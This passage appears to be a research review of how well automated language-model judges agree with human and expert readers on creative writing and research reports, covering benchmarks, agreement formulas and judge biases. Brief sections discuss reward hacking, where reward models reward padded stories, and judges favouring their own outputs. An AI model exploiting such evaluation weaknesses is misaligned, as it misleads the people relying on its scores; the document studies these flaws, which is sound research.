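For *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, all written by language models. They wanted pairs in which neither text had an obvious fault, so they used an automated filter to remove about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt. Eleven evaluators from a professional annotation service, who had eight hours of training, then scored the rest. They gave a 3 to creative work fit for publication, a 2 to competent but predictable work, a 1 to formulaic work and a 0 to fundamentally flawed or off-topic work. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three evaluators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least a point.

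The human preferences here come from a single-score rubric. The 14 automated judges instead read both texts and chose one based on creativity, style and emotional resonance. On average, their choices matched the human preferences 53.9% of the time, which Ying and colleagues describe as barely above chance.

Individual judges varied widely around that average. On the English pairs, Doubao-1.5-Pro reached 68.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7% and Claude 4 Opus 61.0%. With 1,200 pairs, guessing would almost never produce more than 53%, so these judges' choices clearly reflected something the evaluators valued. Others, including o3 at 48.1%, did no better than guessing.

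RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B was 81.8% accurate in English and 73.3% accurate in Chinese. The paper's abstract gives the English figure as the accuracy of "generative" reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose, but no other model reached it. Two other models trained with the same method scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, and the average for all three in both languages was about 65%. The four reward models that give a score without reasoning averaged 52.7%. This average is doubtful because two of the four models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

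Ying and colleagues conclude that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning, but results varied so much within the generative group that this is hard to accept on their evidence alone. In the same test, untrained judges with special reasoning abilities did no better than those without. On LitBench, reasoning lowered the generative reward models' score from 78% when they only named the winner to 72% when they wrote an explanation first.

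Scores varied widely by genre. On fiction, the 14 untrained judges averaged about 53% in English and 66% in Chinese. On Chinese promotional writing, such as advertisements and blog posts, all 14 scored below 50%, with an average of about 38%. A judge's overall score therefore depends partly on how much fiction the benchmark contains. Some of the largest differences between genres mean little, however. Nearly all the percentages for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which implies that there were only 11 pairs. A judge guessing at random would get three or fewer of them right about one time in nine.

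### One judge, eight results

All three tests included DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, so the range of its results shows how much the choice of pairs matters. The tests also used different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide range.

| Texts compared | Source of the preference | DeepSeek-R1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two stories by people (LitBench) | Many Reddit votes | 71.0% |
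| Two AI texts, Chinese fiction (WritingPreferenceBench) | Trained evaluators | 61.6% |
| Two AI answers (Chatbot Arena) | Site visitors | 57.0% |
| Stories from the 2023 study | Three experts | 54.9% |
| Published author or student's imitation | Assumed | 47.3% |
| Two AI texts, English fiction (WritingPreferenceBench) | Trained evaluators | 40.8% |
| AI paragraphs before and after editing | Three professional writers | 39.2% |
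| Published author or AI version | Assumed | 31.5% |

Some of the spread comes from how many people contributed to each label. A LitBench label combines at least ten votes for each story, which averages out much of the disagreement between individual readers, while a Chatbot Arena label records one visitor's choice. If those visitors agree with one another as little as Chakrabarty and Dhillon's lay readers did, even a judge that always picked the text most visitors prefer would be right on only about 63% to 73% of the Arena pairs. No judge in the Writing Quality Benchmark exceeded 60% on them.

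Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay readers and experts can prefer opposite texts, so a judge that agrees more with one group may agree less with the other. For example, the model trained on expert edits has the highest average in the Writing Quality Benchmark but scores only 51.0% on the visitors' choices. GPT-4o scores higher on those choices, though it is near the bottom on almost everything else.

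Filtering can make a benchmark easier or harder. LitBench left out stories with few votes and pairs with nearly equal votes, so the remaining pairs have clearer winners. WritingPreferenceBench also left out near ties, but its other filters removed the errors that a judge finds easiest to spot. It tried to control for length, but less thoroughly than LitBench did. In English, the lengths of the preferred texts varied three times as much as those of the rejected texts, so length may still have helped or misled judges.

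Filtering the training data also matters. Fein and colleagues trained the same small model on three versions of the Reddit data. With 395,000 lightly filtered pairs, the model leveled off at about 65% on the test set. With more than a million pairs that took posting time into account but not length, it reached 70% and strongly favored longer stories. The 43,827 fully filtered pairs gave the best result.

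The last factor is who wrote the texts. DeepSeek-R1 did worst when it compared a published author's text with an AI version, and best when it compared two stories written by people. A judge biased toward AI prose makes many errors in the first case, but the bias matters much less in the second because both texts are human. The 71% on LitBench therefore can't show that the judge is free of this bias. The 31.5% is more relevant for anyone who wants to compare a new model's stories with a novelist's, even though its labels are assumed.

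Within the same benchmark, the results were 40.8% for English fiction and 61.6% for Chinese fiction. Only four evaluators labeled the English pairs, and seven others labeled the Chinese pairs, so the gap could reflect the tastes of a few people as easily as a difference in how well the judge handles the two languages.

### Newer judges, with and without a rubric

The benchmarks after the Torrance-based tests measured how well judges choose between texts, but left open whether a rubric would improve the choice. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. Their LongJudgeBench covers several kinds of long text, and its creative-writing part uses 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. Each judge compared the pairs in both orders, once with a plain instruction and once with a rubric for the task. Even with the rubric, the judge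 picked an overall winner for each pair, so the study didn't test totals added up from separate verdicts.

The rubric barely changed the judges' accuracy on creative writing. GPT-5.2 rose from 52.7% to 57.2%, but with 263 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of up to about six points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 58.4%, and GLM-5.1 fell from 59.1% to 57.8%. Qwen3-32B, an older open-weight model, scored highest, at 63.9% without the rubric and 63.7% with it. On one set of research reports in the same benchmark, a rubric raised the accuracy of these four judges by 11 to 24 points.

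The difference may arise because a rubric for a report can name things a judge might overlook, such as a subtopic the report should cover. A rubric for a story tends to name qualities such as originality, which the judge already knows to look for but may be unable to recognise. The preferences might also be too noisy for any judge to agree with them much more often. Chen and colleagues used existing labels for creative writing, so their test reflects the tastes of the same small group of evaluators and isn't independent evidence that judges are weak.

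GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are more recent than any judge in the three earlier benchmarks, yet they did no better on these pairs than several 2025 models had done on the full English set. Newer models have since replaced both and may perform differently. Han and Kim's comparison of judges included Claude Opus 5.5 and other current models, but it used general chatbot answers and single votes from site visitors, so it doesn't show how well these models judge fiction.

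Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use rubrics in another way, to train a reward model that works without them. They start from a problem with learning from pairs. A model that has to choose between two texts will be right half the time by luck, and ordinary training then rewards it even if its reasons were nonsense. In their method, the reward model writes a critique of both texts before it chooses. A second model, which has learned from critiques by people, writes a short rubric of points that a good critique of this pair should make. It then marks each point as correctly covered, missing or wrong:

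critique score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of points the critique covers correctly, u is the number it misses and e is the number it gets wrong. A critique that covers three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. An error counts twice as much as an omission. The critique gets this credit only if the reward model also picked the preferred text, because rewarding good reasons for a wrong choice could train the model to write convincing critiques whether or not its choice is right.

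Li and colleagues report improvements over other training methods on seven benchmarks, including LitBench and WQ-Arena, which appears to be the Chatbot Arena part of the Writing Quality Benchmark. Their training data include LitBench's own training pairs, so the LitBench test resembles what the model was trained on. The human critiques come from HelpSteer3, a separate collection of preference data, and the training mixture ranges from code and mathematics to safety. The preferences in both writing benchmarks come from Reddit users and site visitors, so a higher score would show that the model predicts those readers better. On the Arena pairs, a higher score could even mean less agreement with experts, since the model trained on expert edits scored no better than chance there.

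## Checking scores of reports and literature reviews

Reports look easier to score than stories because a judge can check many of a report's qualities one at a time. In LongJudgeBench, a rubric made four judges much more accurate on one set of research reports but barely helped them with creative writing. The easiest qualities to check are coverage (whether the report includes the facts and sources it should) and citation (whether those sources support its claims). Readers also want synthesis (an account of how the findings fit together), emphasis on what matters, and help deciding what to do next.

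Suppose two reviews cover research on later school start times. The first summarizes twelve studies in twelve paragraphs. The second covers only nine of them but explains that the studies that found a benefit measured sleep, while those that found none measured exam results. A checklist with one point per study gives the first review 12 and the second 9, but someone planning a new study would probably find the second more useful. Adding the criterion "explains why the studies disagree" would help, but the judge would then have to decide whether the explanation is right, which is harder than finding a citation. A yes/no criterion also gives a key finding the same credit whether it appears in a footnote or the opening sentence.

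### Agreement on single criteria

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, measured criterion-level agreement on 303 reports by three AI research assistants. The reports answered 101 questions, for which people had written 2,593 criteria. Three language models applied the criteria, and nine annotators supplied the human verdicts. The measure of agreement was macro F1, which starts from a separate F1 for each possible verdict:

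F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

For the verdict "satisfied", precision (P) is the share of the judge's "satisfied" verdicts that the annotators also gave, and recall (R) is the share of the annotators' "satisfied" verdicts that the judge also gave. F1 is the harmonic mean of P and R, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the verdicts. A judge that guessed at random, but gave each verdict as often as the annotators did, would have a macro F1 of about 0.50 with two possible verdicts and 0.33 with three.

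With yes/no verdicts, the judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76. When they could also answer "partially satisfied", they scored between 0.53 and 0.57. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity, but some of the drop occurs because guessing scores lower with three options than with two. The best judge covered 52% of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement with two options and 35% with three, so partial credit reduced agreement, but by less than the drop in raw scores. *DRBench Pro* (2026), another benchmark for research reports, also found higher macro F1 with yes/no verdicts for all three judges it tested.

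The wording of the criteria mattered too. Adding short examples raised the yes/no scores by one to three points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered the scores to between 0.51 and 0.56, little better than guessing. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the rewriting changed what the criteria meant, in which case the judge and the annotators were answering different questions.

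Judges and annotators disagreed slightly more often on criteria about references and synthesis than on other kinds. More disagreement about synthesis is to be expected, but references should be among the easier things to check. Rao and Callison-Burch found a clearer contrast when two language models applied 931 criteria to reports on AI research. The models disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or covering them in depth. The study compared the models only with each other, so these figures don't show how often either was wrong.

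Experts also disagree when judging a report on a single criterion. For *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts with about ten years' experience and three language models judged 4,052 pairs of a report and a criterion. On average, a model agreed with an analyst 84.8% of the time (kappa 0.69), slightly more often than two analysts agreed with each other (81.1%, kappa 0.62).

*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports a higher figure from a weaker test. Five annotators saw a judge's scores and reasons for 254 criteria and accepted them as reasonable 97.5% of the time. Like the 90.3% in *R2-Write*, this figure measures how often people endorsed the judge's scores.

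In *ResearchRubrics*, longer reports by Google's and OpenAI's assistants tended to get higher total scores (correlations of 0.24 to 0.28). Longer reports may cover more of what readers need, or they may collect points for material that readers would rather skip. Verdicts on individual criteria don't show which explanation is right, because both the judge and the annotators check whether an item is present.

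### Agreement on finished work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, measured overall agreement on work from 44 occupations. The tasks call for reports, but also for spreadsheets, slides and other files. Experts in each occupation compared unlabeled work by professionals and AI models, and each comparison took over an hour on average. An automated grader built on OpenAI's GPT-5 made the same comparisons. Agreement between the grader and an expert was:

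agreement = average of (1 − |H − A|)

H is the expert's verdict and A is the grader's. Each is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie, so a tie on one side and a clear choice on the other count as half an agreement. The grader agreed with experts at a rate of 65.7%, while two experts agreed with each other at a rate of 70.8%, so the grader predicted an expert's verdict less well than a second expert did. If ties are rare enough to ignore, the pair formula gives a ceiling of between 71% and 82% for agreement with one expert, which is about 5 to 16 points above the grader's rate.

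Agreement also varied between models. The grader agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favor their own output. Both agreement rates were highest for weak models, whose work the experts could easily tell from a professional's and rarely preferred. A grader could match the experts on most of these comparisons by always choosing the professional's work, so adding weak models to the test would raise the grader's agreement rate without improving the grader.

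In *DRBench Pro*, three experts rated 72 reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. The researchers then used several formulas to combine the same criterion verdicts into rubric scores, and compared each formula's scores with the experts' average ratings. Because the verdicts were fixed, any difference in agreement must come from the formula and not from the judge's reading of the reports.

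Experts' overall ratings may depend heavily on faults that an automated judge can check. In *Mind2Report* (2026), a study of commercial reports, an automated measure of hallucinations (invented or unsupported claims) had a rank correlation of −0.69 with experts' overall ratings, while an automated structure score had a correlation of 0.55. Business readers may care more about hallucinations than organization, or the judge may be worse at assessing organization.

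### LitReview Arena

In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare literature reviews written by people and by nine AI systems. They recruited 105 people who had written AI research papers and matched them to topics they knew. The experts saw two anonymous drafts and answered five questions about which was better, and could also answer "tie" or "both bad". Four questions concerned literature coverage, support for claims, structure and suggestions for research, and the fifth was which draft they would rather use as a starting point. The experts made about 3,000 such comparisons.

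The experts ranked the human drafts first on all five questions. On overall usefulness, 904 comparisons between an AI system's draft and a human draft had a clear winner, and the AI systems won 208 of them (23.0%). The researchers also had an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, judge a sample of 500 comparisons. They converted the experts' choices and the model's choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the gap between two ratings to predict how often one side wins.

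On overall usefulness, the experts rated human drafts at 1,669 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 1,449, while the judge rated them at 310 and 2,490. These are Elo ratings, which use the Bradley–Terry formula on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The experts' ratings imply that a human draft would beat GPT-5.2's about 78% of the time, and the judge's imply that it would win about once in 280,000 comparisons. Five hundred comparisons are too few to establish such a small probability. The judge's gap is so large mainly because its choices were very one-sided, which stretches the scale. Its ranking, which is easier to interpret, placed the human drafts eighth out of ten, ahead of only GLM 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

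Zhao and colleagues conclude that the judge's scores agree moderately well with experts' scores on literature coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.552, but poorly on claim support, structure and research suggestions. Each correlation compares two rankings of ten entries, so it does not measure agreement on individual drafts. The last column of the table gives the correlations recalculated from the published ratings without the human drafts.

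| Question | Two experts agree | Judge agrees with an expert | Published rank correlation | Rank correlation for the nine AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 83.3% | 58.6% | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Claim support | 55.6% | 55.4% | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Structure | 63.9% | 59.8% | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Research suggestions | 55.6% | 62.0% | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Overall usefulness | 86.1% | 60.6% | 0.47 | 0.97 |

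The judge ranked the AI systems almost exactly as the experts did, so most of the disagreement is about the human drafts. On overall usefulness, it reversed the order of only two neighbouring pairs of systems, which the experts had rated 18 and 38 points apart. With the human drafts included, the correlations calculated from the published ratings are 0.50 to 0.65. These differ slightly from the published correlations, perhaps because the experts' ranking within the sample of 500 differs from their full ranking. However, the nine systems differ widely in quality, and systems more similar in quality would be harder to rank.

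These figures also don't show that the judge handles coverage better than synthesis. Among the AI systems, coverage has the lowest correlation of the five criteria, although three systems were nearly tied on it, so their order may be partly due to chance. With all ten entries, the gap between 0.55 and 0.47 could come from one or two entries moving a few places. Other judges don't follow the pattern either. GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.67 on coverage and 0.77 on research suggestions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about equally well on both. A small pilot study in biology fits the researchers' conclusion better, with correlations of 0.74 on coverage and 0.47 on structure.

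Agreement on single comparisons is much lower than the correlations for AI systems might suggest. This is partly because a judge that nearly always chose the AI draft would agree with the experts on only about 23% of the clear comparisons with human drafts. If such comparisons made up 30% of the sample, as they did of the full collection, the judge would have had to agree with the experts on about 77% of the rest to average 60.6%. The judge also received half credit whenever the expert chose "tie" or "both bad", which pulls its agreement rate towards 50%.

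How much the judge could improve depends on how often the experts agreed with each other. On both claim support and research suggestions, two experts agreed only 55.6% of the time, so by the pair formula even a perfect judge could match one expert on at most about 67% of comparisons. The judge's 62.0% on research suggestions is close to that ceiling. Its 60.6% on overall usefulness is a clear failure, because the ceiling there is about 93%. These ceilings are rough because the experts' figures probably come from only a few dozen comparisons, since all of them are multiples of 1/36.

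Differences in instructions may explain some of the gap. The experts read guidelines that included good and bad examples and warnings against rewarding smooth prose, long reference lists or generic suggestions for future work. The judge's prompt contained the five questions but none of these warnings.

Zhao and colleagues raised the judge's correlation on overall usefulness from 0.467 to 0.792 by adding expert decisions on similar reviews to its prompt, along with research gaps identified in human drafts. The same number of randomly chosen examples raised it to 0.634. But a judge that kept its original order for the nine AI systems and moved the human drafts to the top would reach 0.98. The judge may have learned from the examples what experts value, or only how to recognise a human draft. Reporting its accuracy separately for pairs of AI drafts would help show which.

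The experts' answers suggest that synthesis matters to them. Across the ten entries, their ranking by overall usefulness correlated at 0.99 with their ranking by structure, 0.96 with research suggestions and 0.90 with coverage. But one expert who compared two reviews of validation metrics in medical imaging found the narrower one better organized, yet preferred the broader one overall because it connected the choice of metric to clinical risks.

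### Comparing machine-written reports

In a smaller study, an AI judge agreed with experts about as well as could be expected. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes unusual research ideas. AI agents ran experiments on ideas from this system and from other sources, and wrote a report on each idea they could test. Most of the evidence about the reports' quality came from GPT-5.5's judgments, so the researchers compared these with the judgments of 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one of ten pairs of reports without knowing where the ideas came from, with five people assigned to each pair.

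The judge agreed with individual experts on 68% of comparisons (95% interval 54% to 80%), while two experts agreed with each other on only 58%. Both figures measure overall agreement, since the judge and the experts each chose the better report as a whole. If all pairs were equally hard, the pair formula would put the ceiling at about 70%, close to the judge's result.

The exact votes support the same conclusion. Only two patterns of votes fit all the published figures. Under these patterns, a judge that agreed with the majority on every pair would have matched 72% or 76% of the 50 verdicts. These values are slightly above 70% because each majority includes the votes the judge is compared with.

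However, ten pairs is a very small sample. The judge matched the majority on eight of them, and random guessing would match at least eight about 5% of the time. A low ceiling also makes the test easier to pass, since a judge can come close to it and still choose the weaker report quite often.

### Why the two studies disagree

The comparison with human writing probably explains most of the difference. Artiles and colleagues tested their judge only on machine-written reports, so the bias towards machine text that other studies also report could not affect the result. A single automated pipeline wrote all the reports, so there were fewer differences in style to distort the judge's scores. In *LitReview Arena*, removing the human drafts nearly eliminates the disagreement in the rankings.

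The studies also used different judges and experts. GPT-5.5 is newer than Qwen3-235B, and in *LitReview Arena*, GPT-5.4 reached a correlation of 0.77 without any examples, compared with 0.47 for Qwen. The *GDPval* grader, also built on a stronger model, agreed with experts at a rate within about five points of the experts' agreement with each other, even though it compared human work with AI work. A stronger judge may therefore be less biased, but *GDPval* covers many kinds of work besides reports, so its figure is only indirect evidence about literature reviews.

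These results are fairly encouraging for someone using automated scores to choose between AI research assistants, at least when the assistants differ clearly in quality. They give much less support to using the scores to claim that an assistant writes better reviews than people do. Scores from a judge like Qwen would have supported that claim for most of the systems in *LitReview Arena*, but the experts on average preferred the human drafts to every system's.

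### How well the experts know the topic

Zhao and colleagues matched experts to topics, while Artiles and colleagues required only a general background in the field. The annotators for *ResearchRubrics* knew their domains but were not specialists in each question. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) tested whether the level of expertise matters by comparing "near-experts" with "deep experts", whose knowledge was closer to the topic of the report. The automated scores consistently correlated better with the near-experts' judgments. However, the deep experts agreed with the model more often on the narrower question of whether an answer was relevant (54.7%, against 43.3% for the near-experts).

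The two groups also reacted differently when they saw that the model's answer differed from theirs. Both kept their original answer in 15% to 17% of cases, but near-experts were more likely to adopt the model's answer, while deep experts generally treated the difference as a matter of opinion. A researcher who checks a judge against people with only general knowledge of a field may therefore overestimate how well it would match specialists, especially if those people see the judge's answer before finalizing theirs.

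## Finding where an automated judge departs from expert readers

An agreement rate shows how often a judge and expert readers differ, but not what they differ about. GPT-4o matched the assumed preference on only 7.5% of pairs comparing a published author with an AI version. This is far below chance, so it must have consistently favored some feature of the AI versions. The judge in *LitReview Arena* ranked nine AI systems in nearly the same order as the experts but put the human drafts near the bottom. When errors mostly go in one direction, a researcher can test the likely causes one at a time.

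### Machine-written text and the judge's own family

According to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), automated judges tend to give higher scores to text that resembles their own output. A judge might therefore favor its own writing, writing by related models, or machine writing in general. Choosing a judge from an unrelated model family reduces bias toward related models, but not a general preference for machine text.

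Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured favoritism in yes/no verdicts. They took criteria that a text really fails and counted how often the judge passed it anyway:

self-preference ratio = rate of wrong passes for the judge's own texts / rate of wrong passes for unrelated models' texts

A judge that is equally lenient with all models has a ratio of 1. On programming problems, where a computer can check every criterion, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were right. A ratio can be very high when both error rates are low. On medical advice, six of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1, four had ratios clearly below 1, and two had ratios not clearly different from 1. GPT-5 had the highest, at 1.54, and overrated its own answers by about 4 points. The reference verdicts for the medical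 advice came from a panel of five models. Every judge was either on the panel or from the same model family as a panel member, which probably hides some of the bias. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was weaker when judges applied yes/no criteria than when they chose between two texts.

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

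excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time but other models' wrong answers even more often, so its excess was −7.6 points. About half of the self-preference results that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined lost statistical significance under this control. The effect persisted in the larger Qwen2.5 models on a set of general chatbot questions, where the excess was 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points for the 7B, 14B and 32B versions but close to zero for the three smallest. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) similarly reports that stronger models favor their own answers more, but often because those answers are better.

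Automated judges can favor their own answers even when the models' names are hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), each judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing who wrote each answer made the effect about 8% smaller, and seven of the eight judges still favored their own answers when the rubric was removed.

Unlike these experiments, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) used fiction, and it found a broader preference for machine text. The researchers collected 100 stories by Reddit users and 100 by five language models. Human readers and an automated judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without being told their sources. The readers rated the two groups similarly, except that they rated the AI stories slightly higher on authenticity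 and elaboration. The judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities. On authenticity, the AI stories scored 0.23 points higher with readers and 0.55 points higher with the judge.

Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but the Llama judge favored stories written by five models outside the Llama family. Choosing a judge unrelated to those models therefore could not have removed the bias. The study is weaker evidence about expert readers because its 115 readers were mostly members of the general public, each story had only about two ratings, and the human and AI stories were written from different prompts.

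### Predictable wording

Models may recognise one another's style because they all produce fairly predictable prose. To measure how predictable a text is, a researcher feeds it to a language model one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average surprise of a text with N tokens is:

S = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(token | the prompt and all earlier tokens)

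A low S means that the text is easy to predict. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e^S.

In Tutone and colleagues' study, the judge tended to give lower scores on all 11 qualities to stories with higher perplexity, meaning less predictable text. But human readers also rated these stories slightly lower, with correlations of −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues found that perplexity alone predicted human ratings of textual quality better than a prompted judge did (a correlation of 0.51 against 0.44). Clumsy or incoherent sentences are hard to predict, so a judge that marks them down may be right. A preference for predictable wording is a bias only if it persists among texts that experts consider equally good.

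### *Is the Judge Its Twin?*

Post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant, narrows the range of what the model writes. If it also narrowed the range of writing that the model scores highly as a judge, the model would reward the same predictable style it had learned to produce. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this by comparing versions of two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from different stages of training. Both families have public versions from before post-training (the base model), after supervised fine-tuning (SFT, in which the model imitates example answers) and after direct preference optimization (DPO, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers). OLMo-2 also has a final version with further training.

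Each of the seven versions wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers read off the probability that it gave to each story, showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then fitted this equation:

p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

Here p is the probability that the judge picks a given story. A negative b means the judge prefers the more predictable of two stories of the same length. As a basic test of competence, each judge also had to choose between a story and the same words in scrambled order.

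| Version | Surprise of its stories, measured by the other family's base model | b when asked which story is better | Chose the real story over the scrambled one as "better" | Chose the real story as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 9.2% lower | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
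| Zephyr base | 2.105 | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | 24.9% lower | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | 24.0% lower | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

Post-training made both families' writing more predictable but barely changed their preferences as judges. On an average pair of stories by Zephyr models, which differed in surprise by 0.40, the OLMo-2 base model was only about 2.3 percentage points less likely to pick the more surprising story. After all its training, it was about 2.8 points less likely. The Zephyr judges, if anything, favored the more surprising story. With only ten prompts, the study could have missed a small shift, but Nik Khah and Bahreini estimate that any shift was at most 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

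The word "creative" caused a much larger problem. Every post-trained judge failed the competence test when asked which text was more creative. Most usually answered "A" whichever text came first, but Zephyr's SFT version confidently chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest it treated "creative" as "unusual". Their question about the better story contained a grammatical mistake ("the more better response"), but the two judges they retested passed with the correct wording too.

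It remains uncertain whether the judges' small preferences favor more or less predictable stories. Each pair compared stories from two stages of training, and the more predictable story usually came from the more heavily trained model. When the researchers controlled for stage, some of the estimates changed sign. They then tried to build pairs of stories by a single model that differed only in predictability. Asking the model for an improbable story didn't make its writing less predictable. Making it choose words more randomly did, but one of the four stories they read from this group contradicted itself about whether a river existed. Picking out the less predictable of its ordinary stories also turned up broken ones. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was more predictable, and preferred the more predictable one in six. They didn't run a judge on these pairs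 because a judge that preferred the predictable stories might only have been avoiding the broken ones.

These results count against the claim that judges favor text like their own. A model's writing can change a great deal while its preferences as a judge stay nearly the same. However, no judge in the experiment evaluated stories from its own model family, so the results don't contradict Pombal and colleagues' evidence of favoritism. The models are also far smaller than the judges in most benchmarks. It is safer to say that many judges favor machine text, and that predictable wording may explain less of this than researchers had assumed.

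A style that chatbots share may be part of the explanation. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much easier each story was to predict for a post-trained model than for its own base model. The stories that became easier to predict were largely the same in both model families, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.80. A shared style could include habits of plot, tone and structure that an average over single words does not capture well.

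### Length, visible structure and order

Post-training had a clearer effect on how the judges responded to length. The coefficient c in the equation measures this response, and if the logarithms are natural, doubling a story's length changes the probability by 0.69 × c. When the question was which story was more creative, doubling the length raised a story's chances by about 0.3 percentage points with the OLMo-2 base model and 7 points with the final version. For Zephyr, the increase grew from 8 to 14 points. When the question was which story was better, doubling the length lowered a story's chances by about 11 points with the final OLMo-2 version but raised them by about 12 with Zephyr's DPO version. A researcher therefore can't assume that every judge favours long texts, or that one judge responds to length the same way under every criterion.

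A preference for length becomes a bias when the extra words add nothing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists faults in stories that a reward model failed to penalise. In one, stories ran well over 2,000 words with needless scene changes, yet scored higher than more focused ones. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Bharadwaj and colleagues that reward models give too much weight to features including length, structure and jargon. A simple test for structure is to add headings and bullet points to a report without changing its words and see whether the score rises. Expert readers should see both versions too, because headings can make a long report easier to use.

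The order in which a judge sees two texts has nothing to do with their quality, so any effect of order is an error. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment, swapping the order changed the probability of picking a story as more creative by an average of 15 points for the OLMo-2 base model and 37 points for its final version. Averaging the two orders cancels a fixed preference for one position, but it can hide uncertainty in the judgment. If a judge picks the first story both times, the average suggests that the stories are equally creative, when the judge may have hardly compared them. Scoring each text separately avoids the problem.

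### Scores bunched near the top

A judge that scores each text separately can give every text the top score. In Tutone and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B gave all 100 AI stories a 5 out of 5 on six qualities, including originality and creativity, while the readers' averages on those qualities were between 3.08 and 3.63. We therefore can't tell from the judge's scores which of the five models wrote the most creative stories, just as we can't use spelling scores to separate the models' essays in the Korean study, where they all got full marks.

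The instructions may have caused part of this. The readers' scale ran from "poor" to "excellent", while the judge's prompt defined a 5 as clear, strong and unambiguous evidence of the quality. A competent but ordinary story can show clear evidence of originality without being excellent. Before calculating agreement, a researcher should count how many texts got each score. If most got the top score, the researcher can describe the upper levels more strictly or ask the judge to choose between two texts. Subtracting a constant from every score would correct the average, but texts with the same score would still be tied.

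### Stated and implied meaning

Expert readers often admire writing that leaves something unsaid. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), one expert compared two accounts of a failing relationship and preferred the one in which a woman walks barefoot and alone on the sand ahead of her partner. That image lets the reader infer the distance between them. The other account stated that "some things, once broken, can never be truly fixed". A rubric criterion such as "conveys the damage to the relationship" would be easier to check in the second account.

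Several findings suggest that judges favor explicit writing. In Tutone and colleagues' study, the judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with its scores for elaboration, while the readers' creativity ratings correlated more strongly with novelty, surprise and value. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* lists a penalty for endings that continue past the story's natural close to restate its themes. But the texts in these studies differed in many ways besides how much they stated outright. None of the studies tested explicitness directly by changing one implied feeling into a stated one and leaving everything else the same.

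*What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) came closer by making controlled changes to five famous literary passages and having the model DeepSeek R1 score each version out of ten. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points, making the voice generic by 2.3 and simplifying the structure by 2.8, so the model's scores depended on more than difficult words. The effects varied widely between authors. A generic voice lowered the score of Virginia Woolf's passage by 5.7 points but George Orwell's by only 0.4. In a related experiment, DeepSeek's reasoning named the author or work for four of five literary texts, so fame may have inflated the originals' scores. No human readers scored the altered passages, so the experiment shows what changed the model's scores but not whether experts' scores would have changed in the same way.

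### Flaws and merits

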